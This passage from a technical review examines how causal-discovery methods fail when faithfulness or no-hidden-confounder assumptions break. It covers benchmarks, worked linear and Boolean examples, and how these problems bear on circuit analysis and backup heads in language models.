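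Three related methods, SCORE, DAS and NoGAM, were the most robust. They estimate the score, which is the gradient of the data's log-density and has one entry per variable. Each entry has a term from the variable's own equation and one more for each of its effects. If a variable has no effects and its noise U is Gaussian with variance σ², its entry is −U/σ², and the derivative of that entry with respect to the variable is the constant −1/σ². SCORE therefore finds the variable whose entry has the least variable derivative, puts it last in the causal order, removes it and repeats on the rest.

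When each pair of variables had a 20 per cent chance of sharing a hidden common cause, these three methods still found a useful order and the others did not. The final graphs were still less accurate, because the regression stage kept false arrows between variables with a hidden common cause. The order also deteriorated more in scale-free graphs. The main comparison includes no method designed for hidden common causes. Montagna and colleagues tested FCI separately because they had no straightforward way to compare its more ambiguous output with ordinary graphs.

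At the highest level of measurement error, only the same three methods beat random guessing, and their F1 scores were only slightly better. Only NoGAM handled linear mechanisms. When samples depended on earlier samples, every method fell to about chance level.

Cancelling paths instead helped several methods, including SCORE, DAS and NoGAM, order the variables better than on the baseline data. For three variables, the equations are X₂ = f(X₁) + U₂ and X₃ = f(X₁) − X₂ + U₃, so X₃ reduces to U₃ − U₂ and is independent of X₁. Montagna and colleagues suggest that the data come from the sparser graph X₁→X₂→X₃, which has the correct order and is easier to learn.

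Their own example contradicts this. In a chain, X₁ and X₃ would be independent once X₂ is known, but in this example, for a given X₂, a higher f(X₁) means a lower U₂ and so a higher X₃. The sparser graph that fits is X₁→X₂←X₃, which places X₃ before X₂. PC returns the same wrong graph for the small cancelling system.

A more plausible reason is the one they give for why these methods are robust in general. Each effect of a variable adds a term to its gradient entry, so variables without effects tend to have the entries with the smallest variance. In the example, with Gaussian noise, the variance is 1/σ₃² for X₃ and 1/σ₂² + 1/σ₃² for X₂, so sorting by variance orders the two correctly despite the cancellation. (SCORE's formal criterion cannot separate them, because X₂ enters the last equation linearly and both derivatives are constant.) Montagna and colleagues also sorted variables by this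 variance alone, and the resulting order was about as accurate as those of SCORE and NoGAM. This explains why cancellation does no harm, but it does not explain the improvement.

PC and GES (which searches for the best-scoring graph) did worse than random guessing on the dense 20-variable graphs in every scenario, including the baseline, so those results can't show how any violation affected them. Montagna and colleagues attribute PC's failure to near-violations of faithfulness, which become common in large, dense graphs. Both methods did better than random guessing on small, sparse graphs.

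For all these results, Montagna and colleagues tuned the threshold for keeping an arrow on each dataset to best match the true graph, which a user who doesn't know that graph could not do. Using default values instead lowered F1 only modestly, with a median loss generally below 0.1 on graphs of ten or more variables.

### Raising a violation in steps

Montagna and colleagues vary the amount of confounding and measurement error, but path cancellation is either present or absent in their data. *TCD-Arena* sets five levels for each of 33 violations. It simulates linear time series with five or seven variables. Each variable can depend on values up to three or four steps back, and sometimes on values at the same step. The study ran ten methods about 30 million times.

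To hide a common cause, *TCD-Arena* adds a variable to the simulation, lets it interact with the others, and deletes its column afterwards. Violation strength is the probability of a link between this variable and each of the others, which rises from 0.135 to 0.7 in the table of settings. The hidden links have weights of 0.8 to 0.9, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for ordinary ones, so the benchmark tests unusually strong confounding. Recorded variables can also affect the hidden one, so deleting it removes intermediate steps as well as common causes. If the reference graph is just the original with that variable removed, the benchmark penalises a method for reporting an arrow that represents a real indirect effect through the hidden variable.

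For cancelling paths, the equations are

X_k = 2vX_j + noise

X_i = (d − v)X_j + 0.5X_k + noise

with v between 0.3 and 0.5. The route through X_k contributes v and the direct arrow d − v, so the total effect of X_j on X_i is d. *TCD-Arena* lowers d from 0.2 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and keeps all three arrows in place.

As d falls, this design also strengthens the direct effect, moving its weight from between −0.3 and −0.1 to between −0.5 and −0.3. This makes the arrow easier to detect by regressing X_i on both of its causes at full cancellation than at the first level, even though it is harder to detect from the correlation between X_j and X_i. Varying the indirect route while holding the direct weight fixed, as in the small system with c = −1, avoids this problem.

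A third faithfulness setting has no cancellation. It shrinks the weights to at most 0.05, so the dependencies still exist but are hard to detect in a finite sample.

The levels are not comparable across violations. *TCD-Arena* sets the first level of each violation to slightly harm a simple baseline, the correlation of each variable with past values of the others, and where possible sets the last to reduce that baseline to chance. The levels can be used to compare two methods under hidden common causes, but not to determine whether hidden common causes do more damage than cancellation.

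The main measure is structural Hamming distance divided by the number of true arrows, calculated at the threshold most favourable to each method. A perfect graph scores 0, and an empty graph scores 1. The following averages cover all the violations and levels and use one configuration per method.

| Method | Approach | Lagged effects | Same-step effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | Baseline | 0.582 | – |
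| PCMCI | Independence tests, related to PC | 0.601 | – |
| PCMCI+ | As PCMCI, with same-step effects | 0.539 | 0.998 |
| Vector autoregression | Linear regression on past values | 0.424 | – |
| VARLiNGAM | Regression plus non-Gaussian noise | 0.408 | 0.692 |
| DYNOTEARS | NOTEARS for time series | 0.445 | 0.515 |

PCMCI did slightly worse than the baseline, and the regression methods did clearly better. PCMCI+ scores almost 1 on same-step effects because it leaves those links undirected, and each undirected link counts as an error. An average over 33 violations is weak evidence about hidden common causes or faithfulness in particular, because only five of the 33 concern those two assumptions, while 16 concern the form of the noise.

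*TCD-Arena* also reports a result relevant to Song and colleagues' method, which has to fix in advance how many earlier tokens can affect the current one. VARLiNGAM's error on lagged effects rose from 0.408 to 0.784 when it was limited to the previous one or two steps in series with effects from up to three or four steps back. Including too many earlier steps raised the error only to 0.429.

*TCD-Arena* deliberately does not test violations of acyclicity, and the paper gives two reasons. The first is that some loops are real and others appear only because the measurements are too far apart in time, so one system can be acyclic at a fine timescale and cyclic at a coarse one, which makes it hard to define a single true graph. The second is that there seemed to be no meaningful way to increase cyclicity in steps. The simulation rules out loops among same-step effects but allows them among lagged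 effects, so a variable can affect its own later values through other variables.

### Near-cancellation, differentiable methods and pretrained methods

*The Structurally Complex with Additive Parent Causality (SCARY) Dataset* (Chen and Fayek, 2023) uses near-failures of faithfulness because exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. It has 40 configurations with 10 to 50 variables. Some contain hidden common causes, near-cancelling paths or selection bias (the exclusion of certain samples), some contain all three, and some none. The number of problems grows with the graph, at about one for every ten variables. SCARY is therefore useful for comparing a method's performance with and without a problem, but not for locating the point at which the method fails.

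*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on differentiable methods such as NOTEARS, which search for a graph by continuous optimisation. Montagna and colleagues barely covered these methods. The paper compares 12 methods under eight violations, in over 70,000 experiments. Four of the violations, including hidden common causes and cancelling paths, follow Montagna and colleagues' settings. The other four are noise that differs between two parts of the data, missing values, the wrong type of mechanism, and rescaled variables. The differentiable methods were robust to every violation except rescaling, as measured by both structural Hamming distance and structural intervention distance, which compares what two graphs imply about the effects of interventions.

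*CausalArena* includes a variety of systems instead of increasing the severity of violations step by step. It has 1,000 synthetic models, 100 models based on real-world processes, and 100 based on scientific formulas. The ranking of methods changes substantially between these groups, and no method ranks first in all three, so success on random synthetic graphs is a poor guide to success on other systems. All the models use acyclic graphs, so *CausalArena* cannot test how methods handle cycles.

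### When the data give away the answer

A method can score well on simulated data without learning anything about causes. Brouillard and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Reisach and colleagues, who recovered the causal order of some synthetic datasets just by sorting the variables by variance. Each variable combines variation from its causes with its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. In the small system with a = b = c = 1, the variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 6.

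Varsortability measures how well the order of variables by variance agrees with their causal order. A value of 1 means that variance always rises from cause to effect, and 0.5 means that variance carries no information about the causal order. Variances in real data depend on the choice of units, so there is no reason to expect them to follow the causal order.

The leak casts doubt on Yi and colleagues' finding of robustness. NOTEARS tends to point arrows at the variable with the larger variance, and several violations leave the order of the variances largely intact. Montagna and colleagues' measurement error preserves that order exactly, because the error's variance is the same multiple of each variable's own variance. A method that infers the causal order from the variances would appear robust to such error but fail on rescaled data, as Yi and colleagues found. This does not prove that the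 leak explains all of their results. Testing that would require combining rescaling with each of the other violations.

Violating an assumption can also remove the information that variances carry about causal order. If c changes from 1 to −1 in the small system, the paths cancel and the variance of Z drops from 6 to 2, the same as that of Y. A method's accuracy might then fall either because faithfulness no longer holds or because the variances no longer indicate the order.

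The usual remedy is to standardise the data by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *TCD-Arena* blends raw and standardised series in five steps, so users can see how quickly a method loses accuracy. Other researchers change the data generator. Chen and Fayek report a varsortability of about 0.5 for SCARY, and Brouillard and colleagues and *CausalArena* point to newer ways of sampling models that avoid such patterns. Including a baseline that only sorts variables by variance also helps, since a more elaborate method should beat it.

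Standardising the variables does not remove all information about the causal order. In the small system with all weights equal to 1, the other two variables predict 67 per cent of the variance of X, 75 per cent of Y's and 83 per cent of Z's. These shares rise along the causal order and do not depend on the units.

Score-matching methods also need to be checked for sensitivity to units. Sorting variables by the variance of their gradient entries depends on units, because recording a variable in units ten times as large multiplies that variance by 100. Montagna and colleagues standardised their linear data after finding high varsortability, and NoGAM still ordered the variables well. They do not describe standardising the nonlinear data, which provide most of their evidence for score matching.

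Methods pretrained on large collections of simulated graphs may have learned the patterns of a generator similar to the one used in the test, which could give them another way to find the answer. *CausalArena* keeps half of its models out of the first public release for this reason, and its developers plan to add new ones over time.

### From tables and time series to activations

Much of the experimental design also applies to activations. A tester can change one assumption at a time, vary the strength of the violation, and compare the results with a baseline that has no violations and with a random graph. Rescaling matters even more than in ordinary data, because sparse-autoencoder features have no natural units. Meherab and colleagues fit their graphs with the same squared error as NOTEARS, so standardising the features and refitting would be an easy first check on the direction of their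 arrows.

The measured results carry over less well. The largest graphs that Montagna and colleagues, Yi and colleagues, and Chen and Fayek describe have 50 variables, and Montagna and colleagues left out PC and GES at that size because both methods took too much computation. GPT-2 small has nearly three times as many attention heads as those graphs have variables, and Song and colleagues' largest synthetic test has about twenty times as many concepts. If near-violations of faithfulness already make PC fail on dense graphs with 20 variables, it is unlikely to do better with a larger number of heads.

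The generators also give each variable its own noise, which activations lack once the prompt is fixed. *TCD-Arena* lists deterministic relationships among the faithfulness violations it does not yet include. Samples may also depend on each other, since consecutive tokens belong to the same text. Every method in Montagna and colleagues' study failed on dependent samples, so treating tokens as independent is likely to cause errors.

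The benchmarks also supply the variables, one per data column. Brouillard and colleagues list as a separate assumption that the variables are suitable for reasoning about the problem. In a neural network, a researcher first has to find the variables, and an imperfect feature resembles a variable measured with error.

Activations are easier to work with in one respect, because researchers can intervene on a network as well as observe it, while most of these benchmarks supply only observational data. *CausalArena* offers interventional data too, but extra interventions help some methods much more than others.

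None of the five benchmarks embeds its graphs in a network's activations, and none includes cycles, so none varies all three assumptions. *TCD-Arena* comes closest because it already varies the degree of hidden common causes and cancelling paths and lets users combine them. To adapt it, a researcher would have to encode its variables as directions in an activation vector, make each variable's own noise adjustable down to zero, and define a reference graph for systems with feedback.

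## Testing faithfulness with redundant and cancelling pathways

Benchmarks create cancelling paths in bulk and report average scores, so a reader can't see which step of a method went wrong. The small system of X, Y and Z is easier to follow. With a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = −0.4, its equations are

Y = 0.8X + U

Z = 0.5Y − 0.4X + V

where X, U and V are still independent, with mean zero and variance one. The route through Y carries an effect of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from X to Z, and the direct arrow carries −0.4. The covariance of X and Z is therefore 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, although X affects Z by two routes.

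### Exact cancellation

Suppose PC is given the exact correlations. It finds 0.62 between X and Y, 0.35 between Y and Z, and zero between X and Z. It deletes the link between X and Z and records that it separated them without conditioning on any other variable. The other two links remain after all further tests, with partial correlations of 0.67 for X and Y given Z, and 0.45 for Y and Z given X. Because PC did not condition on Y to separate X from Z, it directs both links into Y and returns X→Y←Z, with one arrow missing and one reversed.

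The partial correlation between X and Z given Y is −0.30, so testing it would have saved the deleted link. PC never runs this test because it stops testing a pair as soon as it finds one independence.

If the noise is Gaussian, the wrong graph fits the data perfectly. Let X and Z be independent, with variances 1 and 1.25, and let Y = 0.8X + 0.4Z + W, where W is noise with variance 0.8. This model has the same joint distribution as the true one, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them, but the two models imply different effects of interventions. In the true system, raising Y by one unit raises Z by 0.5, and changing Z has no effect on Y. In the model with PC's graph, changing Y has no effect on Z, and raising Z by one unit raises Y by 0.4.

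Changing X alone doesn't reveal the missing direct arrow from X to Z. Setting X to 1 raises the mean of Y by 0.8, which raises the mean of Z by 0.4, and the direct arrow lowers it by 0.4, so the mean of Z stays at zero. But if the experimenter sets X to 1 and holds Y at 0, the mean of Z moves to −0.4, which is the direct effect.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes the same pattern with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder both endangers the hiker and causes the ducking that saves them. Survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it.

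Mueller expects many chains in neural networks to break in this way, and advises researchers to read each arrow in a circuit as a claim only about the two components it joins. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature for "the next item" with no incoming arrows. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. He found a chain leading to it, from features for single numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The example shows that a search aimed at the output can miss causes further back, but it doesn't establish that cancellation hid them, since their effects on the output may have been small.

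### Is exact cancellation too rare to matter?

The usual defence of causal faithfulness is that exact cancellation has measure zero. If c comes from a continuous distribution, the probability that it equals exactly −0.4 is zero. In larger systems too, the weights that cancel exactly take up no volume in the space of possible weights.

But a method working from a finite sample also fails when the paths nearly cancel. If c is −0.35, the covariance of X and Z is 0.05 and their correlation is about 0.045, so causal faithfulness holds. A test at the 5 per cent level needs roughly 3,900 samples to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that correlation. With 500 samples, the test misses the correlation about five times in six, and PC then usually returns the same wrong graph as before.

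Such values of c are not especially rare. If c is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about one draw in twenty lands within 0.05 of −0.4. A large graph has more chances for near-cancellation because it has many pairs of variables and many sets of variables to condition on. Uhler and colleagues proved in 2013 that, in linear systems, the share of weights satisfying strong faithfulness at any fixed threshold shrinks exponentially as graphs become larger and denser.

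The data still contain the information PC needs to find the direct arrow from X to Z. At c = −0.35, the partial correlation between X and Z given Y is −0.26, and about 110 samples are enough to detect it. Given only that Z comes last in the causal order, a regression of Z on both X and Y would therefore find the arrow with a small fraction of the data.

Methods that score whole graphs by likelihood can also choose the wrong graph, because they penalise each extra arrow. Here the graph X→Y←Z has one arrow fewer than the true graph, and its log-likelihood is lower by only about 0.001 per sample. BIC, a common penalty, subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size for each parameter, so the wrong graph scores higher on average until there are about 4,200 samples.

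Another objection to the measure-zero argument is that real systems don't get their weights from a random draw. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler give the example of gene regulation, where one gene may affect another both directly and through a third gene that keeps the second one stable. The indirect pathway's function is then to cancel the direct effect, and evolution favours this cancellation. Training might also favour cancellation in a neural network.

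### Near-violations that arise by chance

In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage near-violations of faithfulness do when they arise by chance. They generated data from random acyclic graphs, computing each variable from its causes with a small, randomly initialised neural network and adding Gaussian noise. The data therefore met the standard assumptions. For each dataset they estimated λ, the threshold in strong faithfulness, as the size of partial correlation that best separates pairs of variables that are dependent according to the graph from pairs that are independent. A low λ means that some real dependencies are hard to distinguish from independence.

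Low values were common even in small graphs. With six variables and an average of one neighbour each, only about half of the systems were strongly faithful at a threshold of 0.03, and about a fifth at 0.1. (By the standard used above for c = −0.35, a correlation of 0.03 takes about 8,700 samples to detect.)

They then tried to remove every obstacle except the limited data. For each of 90 datasets with five variables, they trained a separate network for every variable and every possible set of its causes, using the same architecture that had generated the data. This let them score every possible graph, so a failure could not be due to a poor search. With 80 samples, the procedure recovered 6 of the 90 graphs, up to the ambiguity that observational data always leave. It recovered 26 with 250 samples, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. The datasets it solved with 20 samples had a λ of around 0.2,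 while those that needed 8,000 all had a λ below 0.05.

At 8,000 samples, the average graph still had just under two errors. Olko and colleagues describe this as almost 25 per cent of the edges, based on an average of 8.4 edges per graph. But their target when generating the graphs was five edges, so they probably counted undirected links twice, and the share of wrong edges may be closer to 40 per cent.

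Four published methods that fit neural networks and a graph together (DCDI, BayesDAG, DiBS and SDCD) also did poorly. On graphs with ten variables, their F1 scores for edges ranged from 0.52 to 0.61. More data did not consistently improve the results, and DiBS, one of the two best on these graphs, stopped improving after about 800 samples. Across 90 datasets, the methods made fewer errors where λ was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.46.

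That correlation is weaker evidence than the experiment on five variables. Olko and colleagues measured λ rather than setting it, and graph density could affect both quantities. A denser graph tends to have a lower λ and has more edges to get wrong. The estimates of λ were also noisy. When λ was below 0.01, estimates from repeated samples of the same system had a standard deviation of about 70 per cent of their average. Moving c towards −0.4 in the small system avoids the density problem, because the graph stays the same while λ falls.

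Olko and colleagues conclude that progress within the current approach is fundamentally limited. The stall between 2,500 and 8,000 samples supports this conclusion, but a closer study of ten of their systems is evidence against it. On average, 45.5 wrong graphs scored significantly better than the true one with 800 samples, 7.1 with 2,500 and 1.3 with 8,000. The methods therefore seem more likely to need very large samples than to face a fixed limit. In the abstract of the version published at a machine-learning conference, Olko and colleagues also limit their claim about faithfulness to methods based on penalised likelihood. Researchers can easily record millions of activations, so sample size may be a smaller obstacle in a language model than in biology, provided that they find enough independent prompts.

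### Holding the other routes fixed

Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler generalize the experiment of holding Y fixed into an algorithm. It first changes each variable in turn and records which others respond. In the cancelling system, Y responds to X and Z responds to Y. The algorithm then adds a candidate arrow from the start to the end of every chain, so it adds X→Z even though changing X had no visible effect on Z. To check each candidate, it fixes enough other variables to block all indirect routes and changes the supposed cause again. With Y fixed, increasing X by one unit changes Z by −0.4, so the arrow stays. If c were zero, Z would not change and the algorithm would delete the arrow.

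The algorithm requires a weaker form of faithfulness, in which a change in one variable must show up in another if a single direct arrow is the only open route between them. In a linear system, this only means that each weight must be far enough from zero. Sums of weights along different routes are unrestricted, so those routes can cancel without violating the assumption.

In simulations with ten variables and about 25 edges, Mazaheri and colleagues compared the new algorithm with two other methods that use independence tests. When the paths cancelled, the other two were off by about 15 to 19 edges, while the new algorithm recovered most of the graph. This advantage depended on strong interventions. When the researchers shifted variables by only one standard deviation of the noise, all the methods had similar errors. The comparison also favours the new algorithm because only it could choose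 to change several variables at once.

This approach suits a neural network better than a cell because fixing many activations takes only a few lines of code. The strength of the interventions is harder to carry over to a network. Activation patching keeps shifts within the normal range by using values from other inputs, whereas a shift of ten standard deviations could push a network into behaviour it never shows on real text. The algorithm also assumes no cycles and no hidden common causes.

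### Two pathways that each suffice

Redundant pathways can hide a cause even when no weights are negative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, includes a minimal example. An input X is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B.

Ablating A (setting it to 0) leaves the output unchanged, because B still copies X. Ablating only B leaves it unchanged too. Ablating both makes the output 0 even when X is 1. A researcher who searches by ablating one component at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

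Circuit faithfulness doesn't show which components produce the output. Of the four candidate circuits (A alone, B alone, both, and neither), the first three reproduce the output exactly when a researcher ablates everything else. The empty circuit gives the wrong output with probability p.

A common tie-breaker is to choose the smallest circuit. This rules out the circuit with both A and B, the only complete description, and leaves A alone tied with B alone. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

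Further interventions distinguish the candidates. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result correctly.

The original ablations would also have been enough if the researcher had compared their results with the output of each circuit under the same ablations. In the circuit with A alone, setting A to 0 forces the output to 0. The real network still outputs 1 when A is set to 0 and X is 1, so the unchanged output is evidence against that circuit. The usual score misses this because it is calculated by ablating only components outside the circuit.

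In this example, the result of activation patching depends on the direction of the patch. Noising, which starts from X = 1 and gives one component its value from X = 0, finds no effect for either A or B. Denoising, which starts from X = 0 and gives one component its value from X = 1, finds the full effect for each. If the output were "A and B" instead, noising would find both components and denoising would find neither.

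A generator can move gradually from additive to redundant pathways by setting Y = A + B − rAB and increasing r from 0 to 1. When X is 1, ablating either component lowers the output by 1 − r. When X is 0, injecting either one raises the output by 1 for every r. A method that keeps only components with an ablation effect of at least 0.1 therefore drops both once r passes 0.9, although the causal graph has not changed.

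### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers call the case of A and B overdetermination, meaning that several causes are present and each is sufficient. Mueller illustrates it with two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time reveals no cause.

In preemption, one cause acts and prevents the other from acting. Suzy's rock arrives first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. In a simple network with this structure, A copies X, as before, but B becomes active only if X is 1 and A is 0. The output is again "A or B". The following table compares the two networks when X is 1.

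| Intervention | Overdetermination: B | Output | Preemption: B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Measuring the output alone cannot distinguish the two structures, because their outputs are identical. Recording B while ablating A does distinguish them, because B changes only under preemption. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation finds the active cause and misses the backup, but as the table shows, ablation misses both if the backup is perfect. It finds the active cause only if the backup makes up for only part of the loss.

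Backup heads in GPT-2 small fit that description. On the indirect object task, the main "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures one documented backup's direct contribution to the model's preference for the correct name, which rises from 0.07 in the intact model to 0.21 after the main heads are removed. A randomly chosen head's contribution stays near zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also reports that backups can be found without removing any heads, because even in the intact model they attend to the correct name as the main heads do. Ranking heads by this pattern identifies the backups with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. This method requires knowing how the main heads behave, which researchers know for this task but not for most others.

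### Repair or released opposition

Self-repair is the broader observation that removing a component often reduces the output by less than the component was contributing. McGrath and colleagues found it across the layers of Chinchilla 7B, another language model, and named it the Hydra effect. A backup is only one explanation. According to the summary by Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations and can cause self-repair without another component taking over the task.

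Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model. Suppose that one head adds 1 to the correct answer and a second head responds by subtracting 0.3. Removing the first head also stops the subtraction, so the output falls by 0.7 instead of 1. The 0.3 difference can look like repair even though nothing has compensated for the lost head. On the indirect object task, all seven of the heads they could reach that followed their predicted pattern behaved like the second head in this example.

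Both mechanisms can operate in one model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads (which fetch information from earlier in the text) from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads contributed more with each removal, while heads that suppress copying gradually did so less and had almost stopped by the tenth. Counterweights cannot explain the documented backup in GPT-2 small, because the backup heads' contribution was positive from the start and then tripled.

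In a synthetic test, a method that looks for backups should find one in the preemption network but not in a network with only a head and its counterweight, even though removing the main component causes a smaller loss than expected in both.

There is less evidence for overdetermination in the strict sense. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. He still considers it a problem to miss even a few redundant components. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a method would then miss those kinds every time.

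Testing every combination of components is impractical, because the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller recommends searching greedily over sets of components, and injecting activations as well as removing them. He also proposes building small models with overdetermination and preemption by design, so that researchers can develop methods on cases with a known answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more cautious about scaling up. In the example with A and B, the researcher knows which interventions will separate the circuits, but the paper treats finding them as an open problem in large networks, where a pathway may be redundant only in some contexts.

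### Copies without noise

The redundant network is also a hard case for structure learning. X, A, B and Y have the same value in every record, so any one of them determines the others, and every pair is independent given a third variable. An error-free version of PC would keep deleting links until no two links shared a variable. It would end with one or two of the six links it started with, depending on the order of the tests, while the true graph has four arrows.

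A causes Y, but A does not vary once X is known, so no test can detect the effect from the data. An experimenter who sets A to 1 while X is 0 creates the missing variation and sees Y change.

A test can vary the strength of the violation by changing the amount of noise in a copy. In the linear system, let Y = X + sU and Z = Y + V, with no direct arrow from X to Z. At s = 0.045, the partial correlation between Y and Z given X is about 0.045, so detecting the arrow from Y to Z takes the same 3,900 samples as the near-cancellation at c = −0.35. At s = 0, no sample is large enough, and PC can delete every link to Z. Directly raising Y by one unit still raises Z by one unit at every value of s. Lowering s would therefore distinguish methods that rely on natural variation from methods that can intervene on Y.

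In *Constitution and Causal Roles*, Casini and Baumgartner argue that this problem is widespread in the systems that scientists describe as mechanisms. They were responding to the philosopher Alexander Gebharter, who proposed using PC to find which parts of a system make up a mechanism. They object that the parts jointly determine what the whole does, so a dataset that includes both the parts and the whole contains exact relationships. These often produce independences that the causal graph does not imply.

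One of their examples uses the same "or" function as the redundant network. A person votes by raising the left hand, the right hand or both, and the vote influences a group's decision. Given the vote, the decision doesn't depend on which hand went up, so PC deletes the links between the hands and the decision. Given the positions of both hands, the vote is fixed, so PC also deletes the link between the vote and the decision, which leaves the decision with no causes.

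A transformer contains the same arrangement. Later layers receive only the residual stream, which is the sum of earlier outputs, and not the separate outputs themselves. If a researcher records the components, their sum and a later activation, PC can remove every edge between the later activation and the variables that produced it.

PCD, a variant of PC designed for data with deterministic relationships, still deletes the links between the hands and the decision. It ignores independences that arise because some variables fully determine another, but the vote does not fully determine the decision, so PCD treats this independence as genuine.

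Casini and Baumgartner also simulated an amplifier whose total gain is the sum of the gains of two transistors. They ran PC on 1,000 datasets of 10,000 observations each. On average, 16.4 per cent of the links it drew were false. When they added noise to the total, so that the two gains no longer determined it exactly, the average fell to 1.5 per cent.

Much of that gap depends on what counts as the true graph. The 16.4 per cent figure assumes, as Gebharter does, that the total gain has no causes or effects apart from its relation to the transistors. When Casini and Baumgartner instead allowed the input to cause the total gain, and the total gain to affect the output, only 2.9 per cent of the links in the same results were false. They attribute the improvement to luck, because PC's statistical tests failed to detect many of the exact independences, so PC kept links that an error-free version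 would have deleted. The simulation therefore supports their position less strongly than the voting example, which doesn't depend on a particular test.

Their remedy is to analyse a whole separately from its parts. In the amplifier, PC drew 0.4 per cent false links when they left out the two transistors and 1.4 per cent when they left out the total. For a transformer, the equivalent would be to learn one graph over the component outputs and another over the residual stream.

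## Testing hidden common causes with unrecorded neurons

A small change to the system of X, Y and Z turns X into a hidden common cause. Let X affect Y and Z with weight 0.8 each, with no arrow between Y and Z:

Y = 0.8X + U

Z = 0.8X + V

X, U and V are again independent, with mean zero and variance one. Y and Z both have variance 1.64 and their covariance is 0.64, so their correlation is 0.64/1.64 = 0.39. If the analyst records X, a regression of Z on X and Y gives Y a weight of zero, and PC deletes the link between Y and Z. If the analyst leaves X out, conditioning on the recorded variables can't remove the correlation between Y and Z. A method that assumes no hidden common cause then draws an edge between them, and a regression of Z on Y gives Y a weight of 0.39, even though Z would not change if an experimenter set Y directly.

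More data makes a false edge from a hidden common cause more certain, whereas near-cancellation misleads PC mainly in small samples. If both weights equal s, the correlation is s²/(1 + s²), which is 0.39 at s = 0.8 and 0.04 at s = 0.2. A test needs about 50 samples for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the stronger correlation and about 5,300 for the weaker one. Researchers can record millions of activations from a language model, so even weak hidden causes can produce false edges.

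### Neurons with a common input

Neuroscientists usually record a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. An unrecorded neuron that drives two recorded ones can make them look connected even if they aren't, which neuroscientists call the common input problem. In a simulated circuit they know every connection, so they can measure the error in the inferred connections.

*Effects of hidden nodes on network structure inference* (Huang, 2015) solves some very small circuits exactly. Each neuron has the value 1 when it fires and −1 when it doesn't. A positive coupling J between two neurons makes them tend to match, and a positive bias makes a neuron tend to fire. To infer the couplings from data, Huang inverts the covariance matrix C of the recorded neurons and estimates each coupling as J_ij = −(C⁻¹)_ij, an approximation that works best when correlations are weak.

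In the three-neuron circuit, a hidden neuron has coupling J with each of two recorded neurons, which have no coupling with each other. If the hidden neuron has no bias, the correlation between the recorded neurons is tanh²J and the inferred coupling is

tanh²J / (1 − tanh⁴J).

This comes to 0.22 for J = 0.5 and 0.87 for J = 1, although the true coupling is zero. Part of the 0.87 comes from the approximation, since an exact fit to the two recorded neurons would give 0.66. A strong bias on the hidden neuron removes the false coupling, because a neuron that always fires cannot make the others vary together. The method then attributes the hidden neuron's constant influence to biases in the recorded neurons, whose true biases are zero.

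The four-neuron circuit adds a third recorded neuron, which has coupling J with each of the other two. For J = 0.5 and no bias, Huang's formulas give 0.25 for the absent coupling and 0.64 for the two real ones. A very strong bias on the hidden neuron again removes the false coupling but leaves the real ones at 0.64, so that overestimate comes from the approximation rather than the hidden neuron.

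Huang also considers two recorded neurons joined by a chain of hidden ones. With one hidden neuron in the chain, the formula is the same as for common input, because couplings in this model have no direction. In a directed network, the two arrangements can produce the same correlation, but stimulating one recorded neuron affects the other only if the hidden neuron relays the signal.

Huang simulated 100 neurons with about ten neighbours each, hid increasing numbers of them at random, and inferred the couplings among the rest from 100,000 samples. The error rose with the number of hidden neurons, and most of it came from pairs of neurons with weak or no coupling.

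### Relays and shared noise

Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, use a directed model of spiking neurons. They derive the effective interaction between two recorded neurons, which is the response of one to a spike from the other when hidden neurons are free to react. It equals the true interaction plus a contribution from every directed path that runs from one to the other through hidden neurons. Suppose neuron 1 affects neuron 2 both directly and through a hidden neuron 3. Then

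J_eff(1→2) = J(1→2) + γJ(1→3)J(3→2) / (1 − γJ(3→3)),

where γ is the gain of neuron 3, meaning how strongly its firing responds to input, and J(3→3) is the effect of its own past spikes. If neuron 1 excites the other two and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2, the effective interaction is briefly excitatory and then inhibitory, although no single connection has that pattern.

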